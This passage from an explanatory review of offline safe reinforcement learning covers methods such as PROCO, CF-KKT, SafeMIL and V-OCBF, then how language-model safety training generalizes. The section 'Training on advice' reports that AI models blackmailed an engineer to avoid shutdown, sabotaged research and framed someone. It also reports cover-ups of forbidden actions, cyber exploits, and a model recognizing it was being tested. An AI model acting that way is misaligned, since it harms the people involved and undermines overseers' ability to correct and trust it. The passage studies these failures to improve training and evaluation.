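Safety improved a lot, but the robots also lost a lot of reward. With FISOR and PROCO, the reward was 0.03 or less on six of the 17 tasks, so some of the robots may have stayed safe by attempting very little. The limit is also lenient, since a normalized cost of 1 stands for a total of 10 per run. The method aims for zero cost, but the average cost was zero on only two tasks.

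Xue and colleagues tested the combination with FISOR by removing one part of the method at a time. The results suggest that the cautious cost function accounted for most of the benefit.

| Version | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No simulated violations, relabeled log only | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No relabeling of the log | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
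| No request for extra caution | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checking of the cost function | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Simulated data also used to learn rewards and the policy | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Relabeling the log alone reduced FISOR's mean cost from 10.70 to 1.27, although only seven tasks were then within the limit. The simulated violations accounted for the rest of the improvement. Checking the cost function also mattered, but the ablation of this check removed both the comparison with the safe log and the 100 unsafe samples, so it does not isolate the samples' contribution.

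PROCO remained useful when the training logs contained some violations. Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the unsafe data, using three random selections. The mean cost was between 0.73 and 0.76 with PROCO and between 6.75 and 7.05 for FISOR alone. As they added more unsafe data, PROCO's cost rose moderately, probably because the policy also imitated some of the unsafe actions. With all the unsafe data available, PROCO gave more safety but somewhat less reward.

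Xue and colleagues also prove that PROCO can't make a learner underestimate the danger of a recorded state more than it would without PROCO, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. The guarantee covers the estimates but not the resulting behavior, which was sometimes worse. Adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost on the hopper from 2.19 to 5.86 and CAPS's cost on the walker from 0.39 to 2.83.

A description can fail by leaving out a danger or by relying on something the robot does not observe. In version C of the ramp log, where a handler caught every slide, a description that included only falls would mark no states as unsafe. Adding slides to the description would mark about 25 recorded states. With the scores from the previous section, going fast on a wet ramp would then have a feasibility value of 0.3 and count as unsafe, even though the log contains no falls. Version B has no slides to mark,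 so the dynamics model would have to predict them without any examples in the log.

### What an expert passed up

Sometimes an expert evidently follows a safety rule that nobody can describe. If a driver who wants to arrive quickly takes the longer of two roads, something may be wrong with the shorter one. Inverse constraint learning uses this reasoning to infer the rule from the expert's behavior.

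Suppose an expert always goes fast on dry ramps and slow on wet ones. Going fast on a wet ramp would earn 0.01 more, ignoring falls, so a learner that knows the reward can infer that a constraint forbids it. The operator in version B went slow on half of the dry ramps for no reason, so it is not an expert in this sense. A learner that applied the same reasoning to those crossings would infer that going fast on dry ramps is forbidden, even though the operator did it 4,500 times.

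Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turned this idea into a method called CF-KKT. It rests on a short proof, which assumes that the expert's run earns the highest possible reward among all runs that obey the constraint. If another sequence of actions from one of the expert's states, followed by the best permitted continuation, would earn more than the expert did from that state, then that sequence must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the expert's run would not be the best permitted one.

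To use this result, CF-KKT trains a dynamics model on the expert's runs and takes 24-step stretches from them. For each stretch, it creates 64 altered action sequences and predicts where they and the original actions would lead. If an altered sequence scores higher than the original, counting the estimated value of the final state, CF-KKT treats it as a likely violation. It then trains a neural network *c*(*s*, *a*) to be positive on average over such sequences and at most zero on the expert's steps.

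The KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, provide a second source of information. They describe what must be true at the best point that a constraint allows. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, they are

∇*r* = λ∇*c*, with λ ≥ 0, *c* ≤ 0 and λ*c* = 0.

The gradient ∇*r* points in the direction in which reward rises fastest. If the expert could still gain reward by moving in that direction, then λ is positive and *c* must be zero, so the expert is on the boundary of the permitted region. CF-KKT applies an approximate version of these conditions to each step separately, because applying the full conditions to a whole run made training numerically unstable.

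Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier offline method, on five simulated robots with hidden constraints. The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step run broke the constraint, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
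| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from weaker policies that may have included violations. But Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies for both methods on those 200,000 steps, after removing the ones that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can infer a constraint from safe data, although the full training process was not limited to safe data. Even with CF-KKT, the walker broke its speed limit on about 7% of steps.

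Both sources of information were necessary. Without the KKT conditions and the expert's own steps, the network marked all 200,000 steps as forbidden, and the half-cheetah had no violations because it barely moved. The KKT conditions alone were too permissive on four of the five tasks.

An engineer who knows the form of the constraint needs much less data. For two simulated robots that had to stay above a position of −3, Zhang and colleagues estimated the threshold from a single expert run, getting −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. The ant estimate has a large error, but it errs on the safe side because it forbids some permitted positions. ICSDICE's estimate for the ant was −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

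If the expert is not optimal, CF-KKT can infer a constraint from what is only a habit. An operator who avoids fast crossings because they are noisy produces the same logs as one who avoids them because the robot falls. This error makes the robot too cautious. CF-KKT can also miss dangers, because it searches for violations among altered runs that would earn more reward, and a dangerous action that gains nothing may never appear among them. On the ramp, for example, the expert avoids braking sharply on a wet surface, but CF-KKT would infer no constraint from this because braking that way earns no extra reward.

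The method also needs an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations by the half-cheetah rose from 54.3 to 133.5. When they also trained the network to match the reward's gradient, violations fell to 51.1. On the ant with limited joint speeds, violations rose from 15.3 to 67.0 even with the gradient matched.

### A few labeled failures

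Another option is to collect a small number of bad runs, such as reported crashes, and label each one as a whole. Nobody then has to identify the dangerous steps or write a formal safety rule. But most steps in a bad run may be harmless, so the learner has to work out which ones made it bad.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples. It starts with 50 labeled bad runs and 200 unlabeled runs, some low-cost and some high-cost. In each training step, SafeMIL draws 128 short segments from the bad runs and 128 from the unlabeled ones. It trains a cost function to give the first group a higher total than the second. The final policy imitates the unlabeled runs but gives less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

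Large groups make the comparison more reliable. If a fraction α of the unlabeled runs are good, a group of *K* whole runs contains at least one good run with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α = 10%, the chance that a group contains at least one good run is 10% for a single run, 57% for eight, and nearly 100% for 128. A group with at least one good run should have a lower total cost than a group of bad ones, provided that the bad runs all have similar costs. The formula is only a rough guide to how the method works in practice, because a short segment of a bad run may contain nothing bad.

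Burnwal and colleagues compared SafeMIL with copying all the unlabeled runs and with three methods that also used the labeled bad runs. The costs in the table are relative to COptiDICE, which had access to the true rewards and costs, so a policy with a score of 0 matched COptiDICE and a policy with a negative score did better.

| Task | Copy unlabeled runs | Best of the alternatives | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
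| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Navigation to goals | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Moving in a circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL did best on four tasks, but on the circle task its cost was about eight times that of the best alternative, which learned a reward that favored unlabeled runs over bad ones. SafeMIL also had some very unsafe runs that don't show up in the averages. On the button task, the worst 20% of its runs had a relative cost of 97.

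A later method by the same researchers can also depart from the recorded actions in search of safer ones. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, again compare bad segments with unlabeled ones to learn a cost for each step. They add a second training objective that gives neighboring steps in the same run similar internal representations. OSIL then estimates the total future cost *Q* of each action and trains the policy to minimize

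−log π(*a* | *s*) + α*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)).

The first term rewards imitating the recorded actions, and the second penalizes actions that seem likely to lead to harm. The weight α, which is different from the fraction in the previous formula, rises when the policy's actions look more dangerous than the recorded ones. On six tasks of the same kinds, OSIL's overall safety score was about 2.8 times better than the best alternative's.

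The results depend on which failures the labeled set contains. On the circle task, OSIL became less safe as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but it still did better than the alternatives. It also outperformed them when 20% of the labels were wrong. But when they filled part of the bad set with runs that had merely earned a low reward, the set contained too little high-cost behavior, and no method learned a safe policy on either task they tried.

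A few recorded falls would help with version B of the ramp log. If all 50 labeled runs were fast crossings of wet ramps, the learner could heavily penalize that combination, which never occurs in the unlabeled runs. But if the same faulty robot had made all 50 crossings and the log identified it, the learner might attribute the falls to the robot instead. The learner would also learn nothing about icy ramps.

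Labeled failures don't show how common failure is. 50 saved falls could come from 1,000 fast crossings with a 5% fall rate or from 50,000 with a 0.1% rate. The learner would receive the same 50 runs and avoid going fast in both cases, even though 0.1% is well below the break-even rate of 1%. To tell the cases apart, an engineer would need to know how many crossings ended safely.

### Where to trust a learned dynamics model

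PROCO and CF-KKT simulate events missing from the log, but their dynamics models come from that same log or from an expert's safe runs. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO identifies infeasible states if, for every state and action, the true next state is among the networks' predictions. No one can check this condition for actions missing from the log. Choosing the five networks that best predict held-out records tests only how well they predict steps like those in the log.

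Errors also accumulate as a simulation continues, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. PROCO therefore simulates only one step by default, and the cautious cost function compensates for the short simulation by treating states closer to the recorded ones as dangerous. The table shows the mean cost on each of the two kinds of tasks when simulations are longer.

| Steps simulated | Navigation tasks | Speed-limit tasks |
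|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 6.18 | 0.18 |

Five-step simulations made the navigation robots far less safe but had little effect on the robots in the speed-limit tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamics models, which were more accurate for the speed-limit tasks.

In these simulations, breaking a speed limit adds to the cost but does not change the physics, so a model trained on safe speeds can make reasonable predictions slightly above the limit. On a wet ramp, the danger comes from a change in the physics. Once the wheels lose their grip, the robot no longer responds to commands as it did in the log. Five networks trained on version B could all predict that a fast robot would stay upright, and checking their predictions against a perfect description of a fall would then find nothing unsafe.

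CF-KKT uses its dynamics model much further from the data. In the robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues added so much noise that more than 60% of the altered commands hit the robot's limits, and they simulated 24 steps. Between 92% and 100% of the selected runs contained at least one state that the hidden constraint forbade. However, this check applied the constraint to the predicted states, so it does not show that the real robot would have reached them. This matters less for CF-KKT than it would for PROCO, because a forbidden state is a useful example for learning a constraint on states even if the model is wrong about how to reach it.

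Some methods avoid simulation during training. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a safety filter from recorded steps and a safety function ℓ(*x*) that an engineer supplies. The function is negative in failure states and could, for example, measure the distance to an obstacle. Their method learns a barrier value *B* that satisfies

*B*(*x*ₜ) = min{ℓ(*x*ₜ), max over actions of *B*(*x*ₜ₊₁)}.

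This is the feasibility recursion from the previous section with the signs reversed, so a state counts as safe if *B* is zero or more. To avoid relying on unrecorded actions, the training procedure gives more weight to the best recorded outcomes instead of searching over all possible actions. After deployment, the filter changes a planned action as little as possible while keeping *B* from falling too quickly.

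A graded safety function gives the learner more information than a signal that only marks failures, because it distinguishes a near-miss from a comfortable margin. But it can still be misleading when someone has intervened. If the handler in version C caught a sliding robot 10 centimeters from the edge of the ramp, the smallest recorded margin would be 10 centimeters, and the slide would count as safe.

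Tayal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe for one more step if there are no learning or approximation errors. But while running, the filter needs a dynamics model to calculate how each action would change *B*. If engineers fitted that model to slow crossings of wet ramps, it could overestimate the robot's grip at high speed, and the filter could allow a fast crossing that ends in a fall.

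## Does language-model safety training reach situations it did not include?

Developers of language models also train for safety on examples that leave out most of the situations the model will face. Here the state is the conversation or task so far, and the action is the model's next reply or tool call (a command to other software, such as an email program). The log is a fixed set of examples. Some are demonstrations of good replies, and others are preferences, in which a rater chose the better of two replies to the same prompt. If all the examples are ordinary chats, the log contains no states in which the model could send an email or delete a file.

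The ramp analogy is weak in one important way, because developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text before any safety training. A model whose safety examples never mention blackmail has still learned from many descriptions of it, including explanations of why it is wrong, whereas a robot trained on version B of the ramp log has no information about falls. That text also contains bad examples, such as science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Safety training therefore has less to teach, but it also has to override some of what the model already learned.

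Overlap also means less for language models. A model gives every possible reply a positive probability, so its support formally includes every reply. But a 100-word reply has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰ if each word has a probability of one half. A log of the model's own output would then have a concentrability coefficient of about 10³⁰ for a policy that always gave this reply, which is no more useful than an infinite coefficient.

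### What preference pairs leave open

Developers commonly use preferences in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to the recorded pairs, so that it gives preferred replies higher scores. The language model then writes new replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the new policy π close to a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

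KL = average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over replies *y* from the new policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor new replies. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred reply *y*⁺ in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected reply *y*⁻. Its training loss depends on the pair only through the difference

β ln(π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺)) − β ln(π(*y*⁻)/π_ref(*y*⁻)).

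Halving the probability of both replies leaves this difference unchanged. Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot, and raters compared only two ways of crossing a wet ramp, slowly on the left and slowly on the right. A policy that crosses slowly on the left 60% of the time and slowly on the right 40% has the same loss as one that crosses slowly on the left 30% of the time, slowly on the right 20%, and fast the other 50%.

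In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can fail even if training also closely constrains the level of the probabilities. In their example, the reference model gives only two of three possible replies. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as a reply's reward, up to a constant. Suppose β is 0.1 and this implied reward is only 0.01 too low for both recorded replies. Each then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third reply, which no rater has seen. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a log that covers every possible policy.

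RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on replies from the current model. If the model starts to give a reply that the reference model almost never gives, that reply appears in the samples and incurs a penalty. The reference model itself has no penalty, so a trained model that does at least as well must make up for its own penalty with higher scores. If all scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the gain is at most 2*R*, and therefore

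KL ≤ 2*R*/β.

The log then has to cover only the policies within this distance of the reference model. The sampled replies need no new ratings, so Song and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, their hybrid method won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, but still did worse than RLHF. The KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. These experiments measured reply quality and distance from the reference model, not safety.

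A rare harm can become much more common even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the probability of a harmful reply rises from one in a billion to 1%, while the other replies keep their relative frequencies. The harmful reply is now ten million times as common, but the KL divergence is only 0.15, because it weights the logarithm of that increase by the new probability, 1%. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound above allows a divergence of up to 20.

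Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, partly for this reason, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average of π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) over the new policy's replies, minus 1. It uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it is about 100,000 in the example. The change takes one line in DPO and is a form of pessimism. The resulting guarantee requires only that the log cover one good policy. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* found that the protection may not last through later online training. Staying close to the reference model also does not help in situations where that model already behaves badly.

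Moving away from the recorded replies can also be useful. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 replies were described by the same 16 numerical features, and the data compared only 50 of the replies. Both RLHF and DPO learned to favor the best reply, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, the replies had no features in common, so the data contained no information about the quality of the unseen ones, but DPO still raised their average probability. Whether safety training carries over to a new situation similarly depends on which situations the model has learned to treat as similar. Developers have to test for this because they cannot tell from a list of the training prompts.

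### Training on advice

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which models from several developers acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later research, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the full account of that research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behavior mainly to a gap in the safety data. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, while the tests let the model act on its own. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations the model falls back on its pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were a dramatic story. SPIBB similarly falls back on copying the operator where records are scarce, which is better than copying science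 fiction if the operator is careful.

Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and the different name may have weakened the link to its safety training. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail or written to resemble the tests.

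Kutasov and colleagues then compared several sets of training examples. One set put the model in dilemmas much like the tests and showed it declining to do anything unethical. Another used the same kind of dilemma, but the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. In a third, called "difficult advice", a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice in an ordinary chat. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

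| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice examples improved scores on the original tests as much as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a separate automated assessment that covered a wider range of misbehavior, which training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce. A developer who trained on those dilemmas and looked only at the original tests would have thought the problem nearly solved.

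Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The low blackmail rate may also overstate the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses this problem.

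The advice examples differ greatly from the tests in format, since they involve no tools and no threat to the model, but their moral content is fairly close. In both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. By contrast, slow and fast crossings of a wet ramp have no moral principle in common.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the situations. A model drafted each reply in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, so the quality of the replies mattered more than the advice format. Testing whether distant situations teach more than similar ones would require editing both sets of replies equally carefully.

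Other changes to the training data also helped. In a different experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also took ordinary chats with harmful requests, varied the instructions before them and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the dilemma tests then improved faster during training. This fits the idea that the original data covered too few kinds of situation, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool descriptions from that of the varied instructions.

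Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey reports that recent unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems includes cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods have probably not fully solved the problem of poor generalization.

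The two accounts are compatible, because training can carry over to a test unlike its training data and still fail in another situation that nobody thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues measured how particular training sets affected results on particular tests, mostly with models from 2025, while Lindsey describes alignment training in general. Kutasov and colleagues also say that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

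### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Even tests that resemble real use include far fewer prompts. A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to answer billions. If none of the thousand replies is harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence bound given by the rule of three.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one comes to producing a harmful reply. They can do this because a model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times in a test without hurting anyone, whereas a robot can't repeat a wet crossing so cheaply. Their method works as follows:

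1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a reply shows the harmful behavior. For one specific reply, calculate *p* from the probabilities the model gives to its words. For a broader behavior, generate many replies and count.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
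4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

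For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the method predicts that it will halve again each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The last column of the table assumes one reply per prompt.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous prompt | Chance of at least one harmful reply |
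|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 99.7% |

A test of 1,000 replies would almost certainly find nothing, yet harm would be nearly certain after a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for much larger sets. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model to set it up for a particular use, and forecast how many would lead the model to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its own power. The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors, for this method and for a simpler one that fits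 a normal curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of any harmful reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

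The tail method is clearly better, but an error of a factor of 20 or 50 is large for deciding whether to release a model. Some forecasts were much closer. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings for this quantity, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. Overestimating is the safer mistake here. But the forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different random sample can change it a lot.

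Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply. This takes little compute but doesn't count replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies repeatedly and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

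The largest forecasts covered prompt sets about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but did not test this, and the most dangerous prompts may not follow the same line as the rest. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the behavior. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, so the line would usually be fitted without any. A release with 100,000 prompts would include about two.

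The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their prompts to the model or when ordinary users give it new kinds of work. In the terms used for the ramp, the forecast can help with a practical violation of overlap but not a structural one. For example, a forecast from chats without tools would contain no evidence about how often the model blackmails someone once it has access to email. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with prompts from real use after release, which would make them less vulnerable to such changes.

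## What data should be collected, and how can that be done safely?

An engineer who wants the robot in version B to go fast on wet ramps can't use the log to justify the change. The evidence has to come from new crossings, or from people or simulators that can substitute for them.

### How many trials

Going fast on a wet ramp is worthwhile only if it causes a fall less than 1% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, the robot must complete so many fast crossings without a fall that a robot with a 1% fall rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on testing self-driving cars, give the number of trials as

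*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the lowest acceptable chance that a trial ends safely. With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.99, the formula gives 298.1, so the robot needs 299 trials. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 300. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

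The time this takes depends on how often the robot goes fast on wet ramps, which make up a tenth of all crossings.

| Source of the fast crossings | Total crossings needed | Expected falls at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Version A's operator, fast on 1% of wet ramps | 299,000 | 15 |
| A new policy, fast on 10% of wet ramps | 29,900 | 15 |
| Trials arranged for the purpose | 299 | 15 |

Arranging trials saves time but does not prevent falls. At the true risk of 5%, the robot takes 20 trials on average to fall for the first time, and it has less than one chance in four million of completing all 299 without falling. An engineer who stops at the first fall can therefore expect one fall instead of the 15 expected over all 299 trials.

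Stopping the test at the first fall is valid only if the engineer treats that fall as a final failure. A robot with a fall rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the engineer restarted the test after every failure, that robot would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The test also rejects many robots that are safe enough. A robot with a fall rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time. Planning for 473 trials and allowing one fall gives the same confidence and raises that figure to 92%.

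The formula assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions in which the robots will later be used. Suppose the engineer used only ten ramps, and each ramp either always caused falls or never did. The 299 crossings would then provide no more evidence than ten crossings, one per ramp, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous ramps would be 25.9%. Varying the ramps, loads and robots is therefore as important as reaching the required number of crossings.

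Measuring the fatality rate of self-driving cars would take an impractical amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million fatality-free miles needed to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, just as estimating the rate of falls on the ramp that precisely would take 96 falls.

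An engineer can make each fall less harmful by testing on an empty ramp with foam at the bottom. The precautions should not change the probability of a fall. Foam doesn't, because the robot reaches it only after falling. A rope that steadies the robot would make falls less likely, and removing the robot's cargo could also change their probability by changing the wheels' grip.

### What to record

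New data are easier to interpret if the log includes details that many existing logs omit.

| Detail | Use |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | Gives exact importance weights |
| Information available when choosing | Shows what guided the choice |
| Proposed and executed actions | Shows what the machine would have done without an intervention |
| Wheel slip, distance to obstacles and other warning signs | Identifies near-misses and recoveries |
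| Time and reason for any intervention | Separates a rescue from a routine takeover |
| Reason the run ended | Separates an accident from an empty battery or a finished delivery |

Software that chooses actions at random can record the probability of each choice, so nobody has to estimate importance weights from a robot's few crossings of a wet ramp. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a system that logs each decision when it is made and adds the reward later. Logging the decision immediately matters because the ramp may have dried by the time someone tries to reconstruct what the robot observed.

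Near-misses can reveal a danger much sooner than accidents do. Suppose the robot skids on 20% of fast wet crossings, regains its grip three times out of four, and otherwise falls. The fall rate is still 5%. In ten fast crossings, there is a 60% chance of seeing no falls but only an 11% chance of seeing no skids. Estimating the fall rate also requires knowing how often skids lead to falls. If only one skid in a hundred did, the fall rate would be 0.2%, and going fast would be worthwhile.

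Recoveries help show what to do once trouble starts. If a robot falls whenever it brakes during a skid, a log of falls shows that braking fails but not whether easing off the motor would work. If the log also contains skids in which the robot eased off and stayed upright, a learner can compare the two responses.

Kalra and Paddock explain that after a safety driver takes over, developers can analyze what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have crashed. Developers need a record of the car's intended action to do this, and the result is still a prediction.

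Learning programs can also learn from the takeover itself. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that assigns a negative reward when a person takes over. In version C of the ramp log, a penalty of 1 for each catch would give fast wet crossings an average score of 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, which is correct. But if the handler also caught the robot during harmless skids, the average would fall to −0.19, so an anxious handler could make a useful action look dangerous.

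### Where new data help most

The engineer can choose where to collect data by comparing how much each set of trials would lower the upper bound on harm. Version B has already made 4,500 fast crossings of dry ramps without a fall. Another 299 without a fall would lower the 95% bound on dry falls from 0.060% to 0.056% of all crossings. The same number of fast crossings on wet ramps without a fall would lower the bound on wet falls from 10% to 0.1% of all crossings.

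The robot could use the wetness sensor described earlier to start those trials on ramps just above the controller's limit of 20, and move to wetter ramps only while skids remained rare. This would be safer than starting with the wettest ramps, but it relies on skids becoming more common before the robot falls, so it would fail if the wheels lost their grip suddenly.

More varied data can also make a learner less safe if it imitates everything in the log. Broader logs weakened the useful bias in some pessimistic learners, and PROCO acted less safely when its developers added unsafe data. Dangerous trials therefore need labels so that the learner can use them as examples of what to avoid.

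### Small random changes to the policy

Choosing actions at random has an advantage over observing what operators choose, because unrecorded impressions, such as how damp a ramp looks, can influence operators but not a random choice. If software picked the speed at random for each crossing, the fast and slow crossings would, on average, involve equally slippery ramps.

A common way to collect data is to follow the current policy most of the time and otherwise choose actions uniformly at random. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that this learns less than it could. It proposes a method based on water-filling, which allocates a fixed amount by raising the lowest levels first. The table shows this for a robot with four speeds that may depart from its current policy 10% of the time.

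| Speed | Current policy | Uniform exploration | Lowest levels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 70% | 65.5% | 63% |
| Slow | 20% | 20.5% | 18% |
| Medium | 10% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Fast | 0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

Both kinds of exploration keep at least 90% of each original probability, but the second collects nearly four times as many fast crossings. Zhu and Kveton call a data-collection policy safe if its reward stays competitive with the current policy's. This definition suits an online platform that risks losing some revenue, but it allows rare injuries if the average reward stays high enough. The method also explores most where the operator has acted least, and a careful operator may have held back there because of a danger.

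Randomization therefore suits cases where even the worst outcome is tolerable. The robot can safely alternate between fast and slow speeds on dry ramps. On wet ramps, the engineer could randomize between two similar speeds if independent evidence showed that neither could cause a serious fall. Randomly lifting the controller's ban would produce the same 15 expected falls per 299 trials as any other method.

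### Expert labels where the learner goes

A policy that copies an expert can drift into states the expert never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collect the missing examples with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

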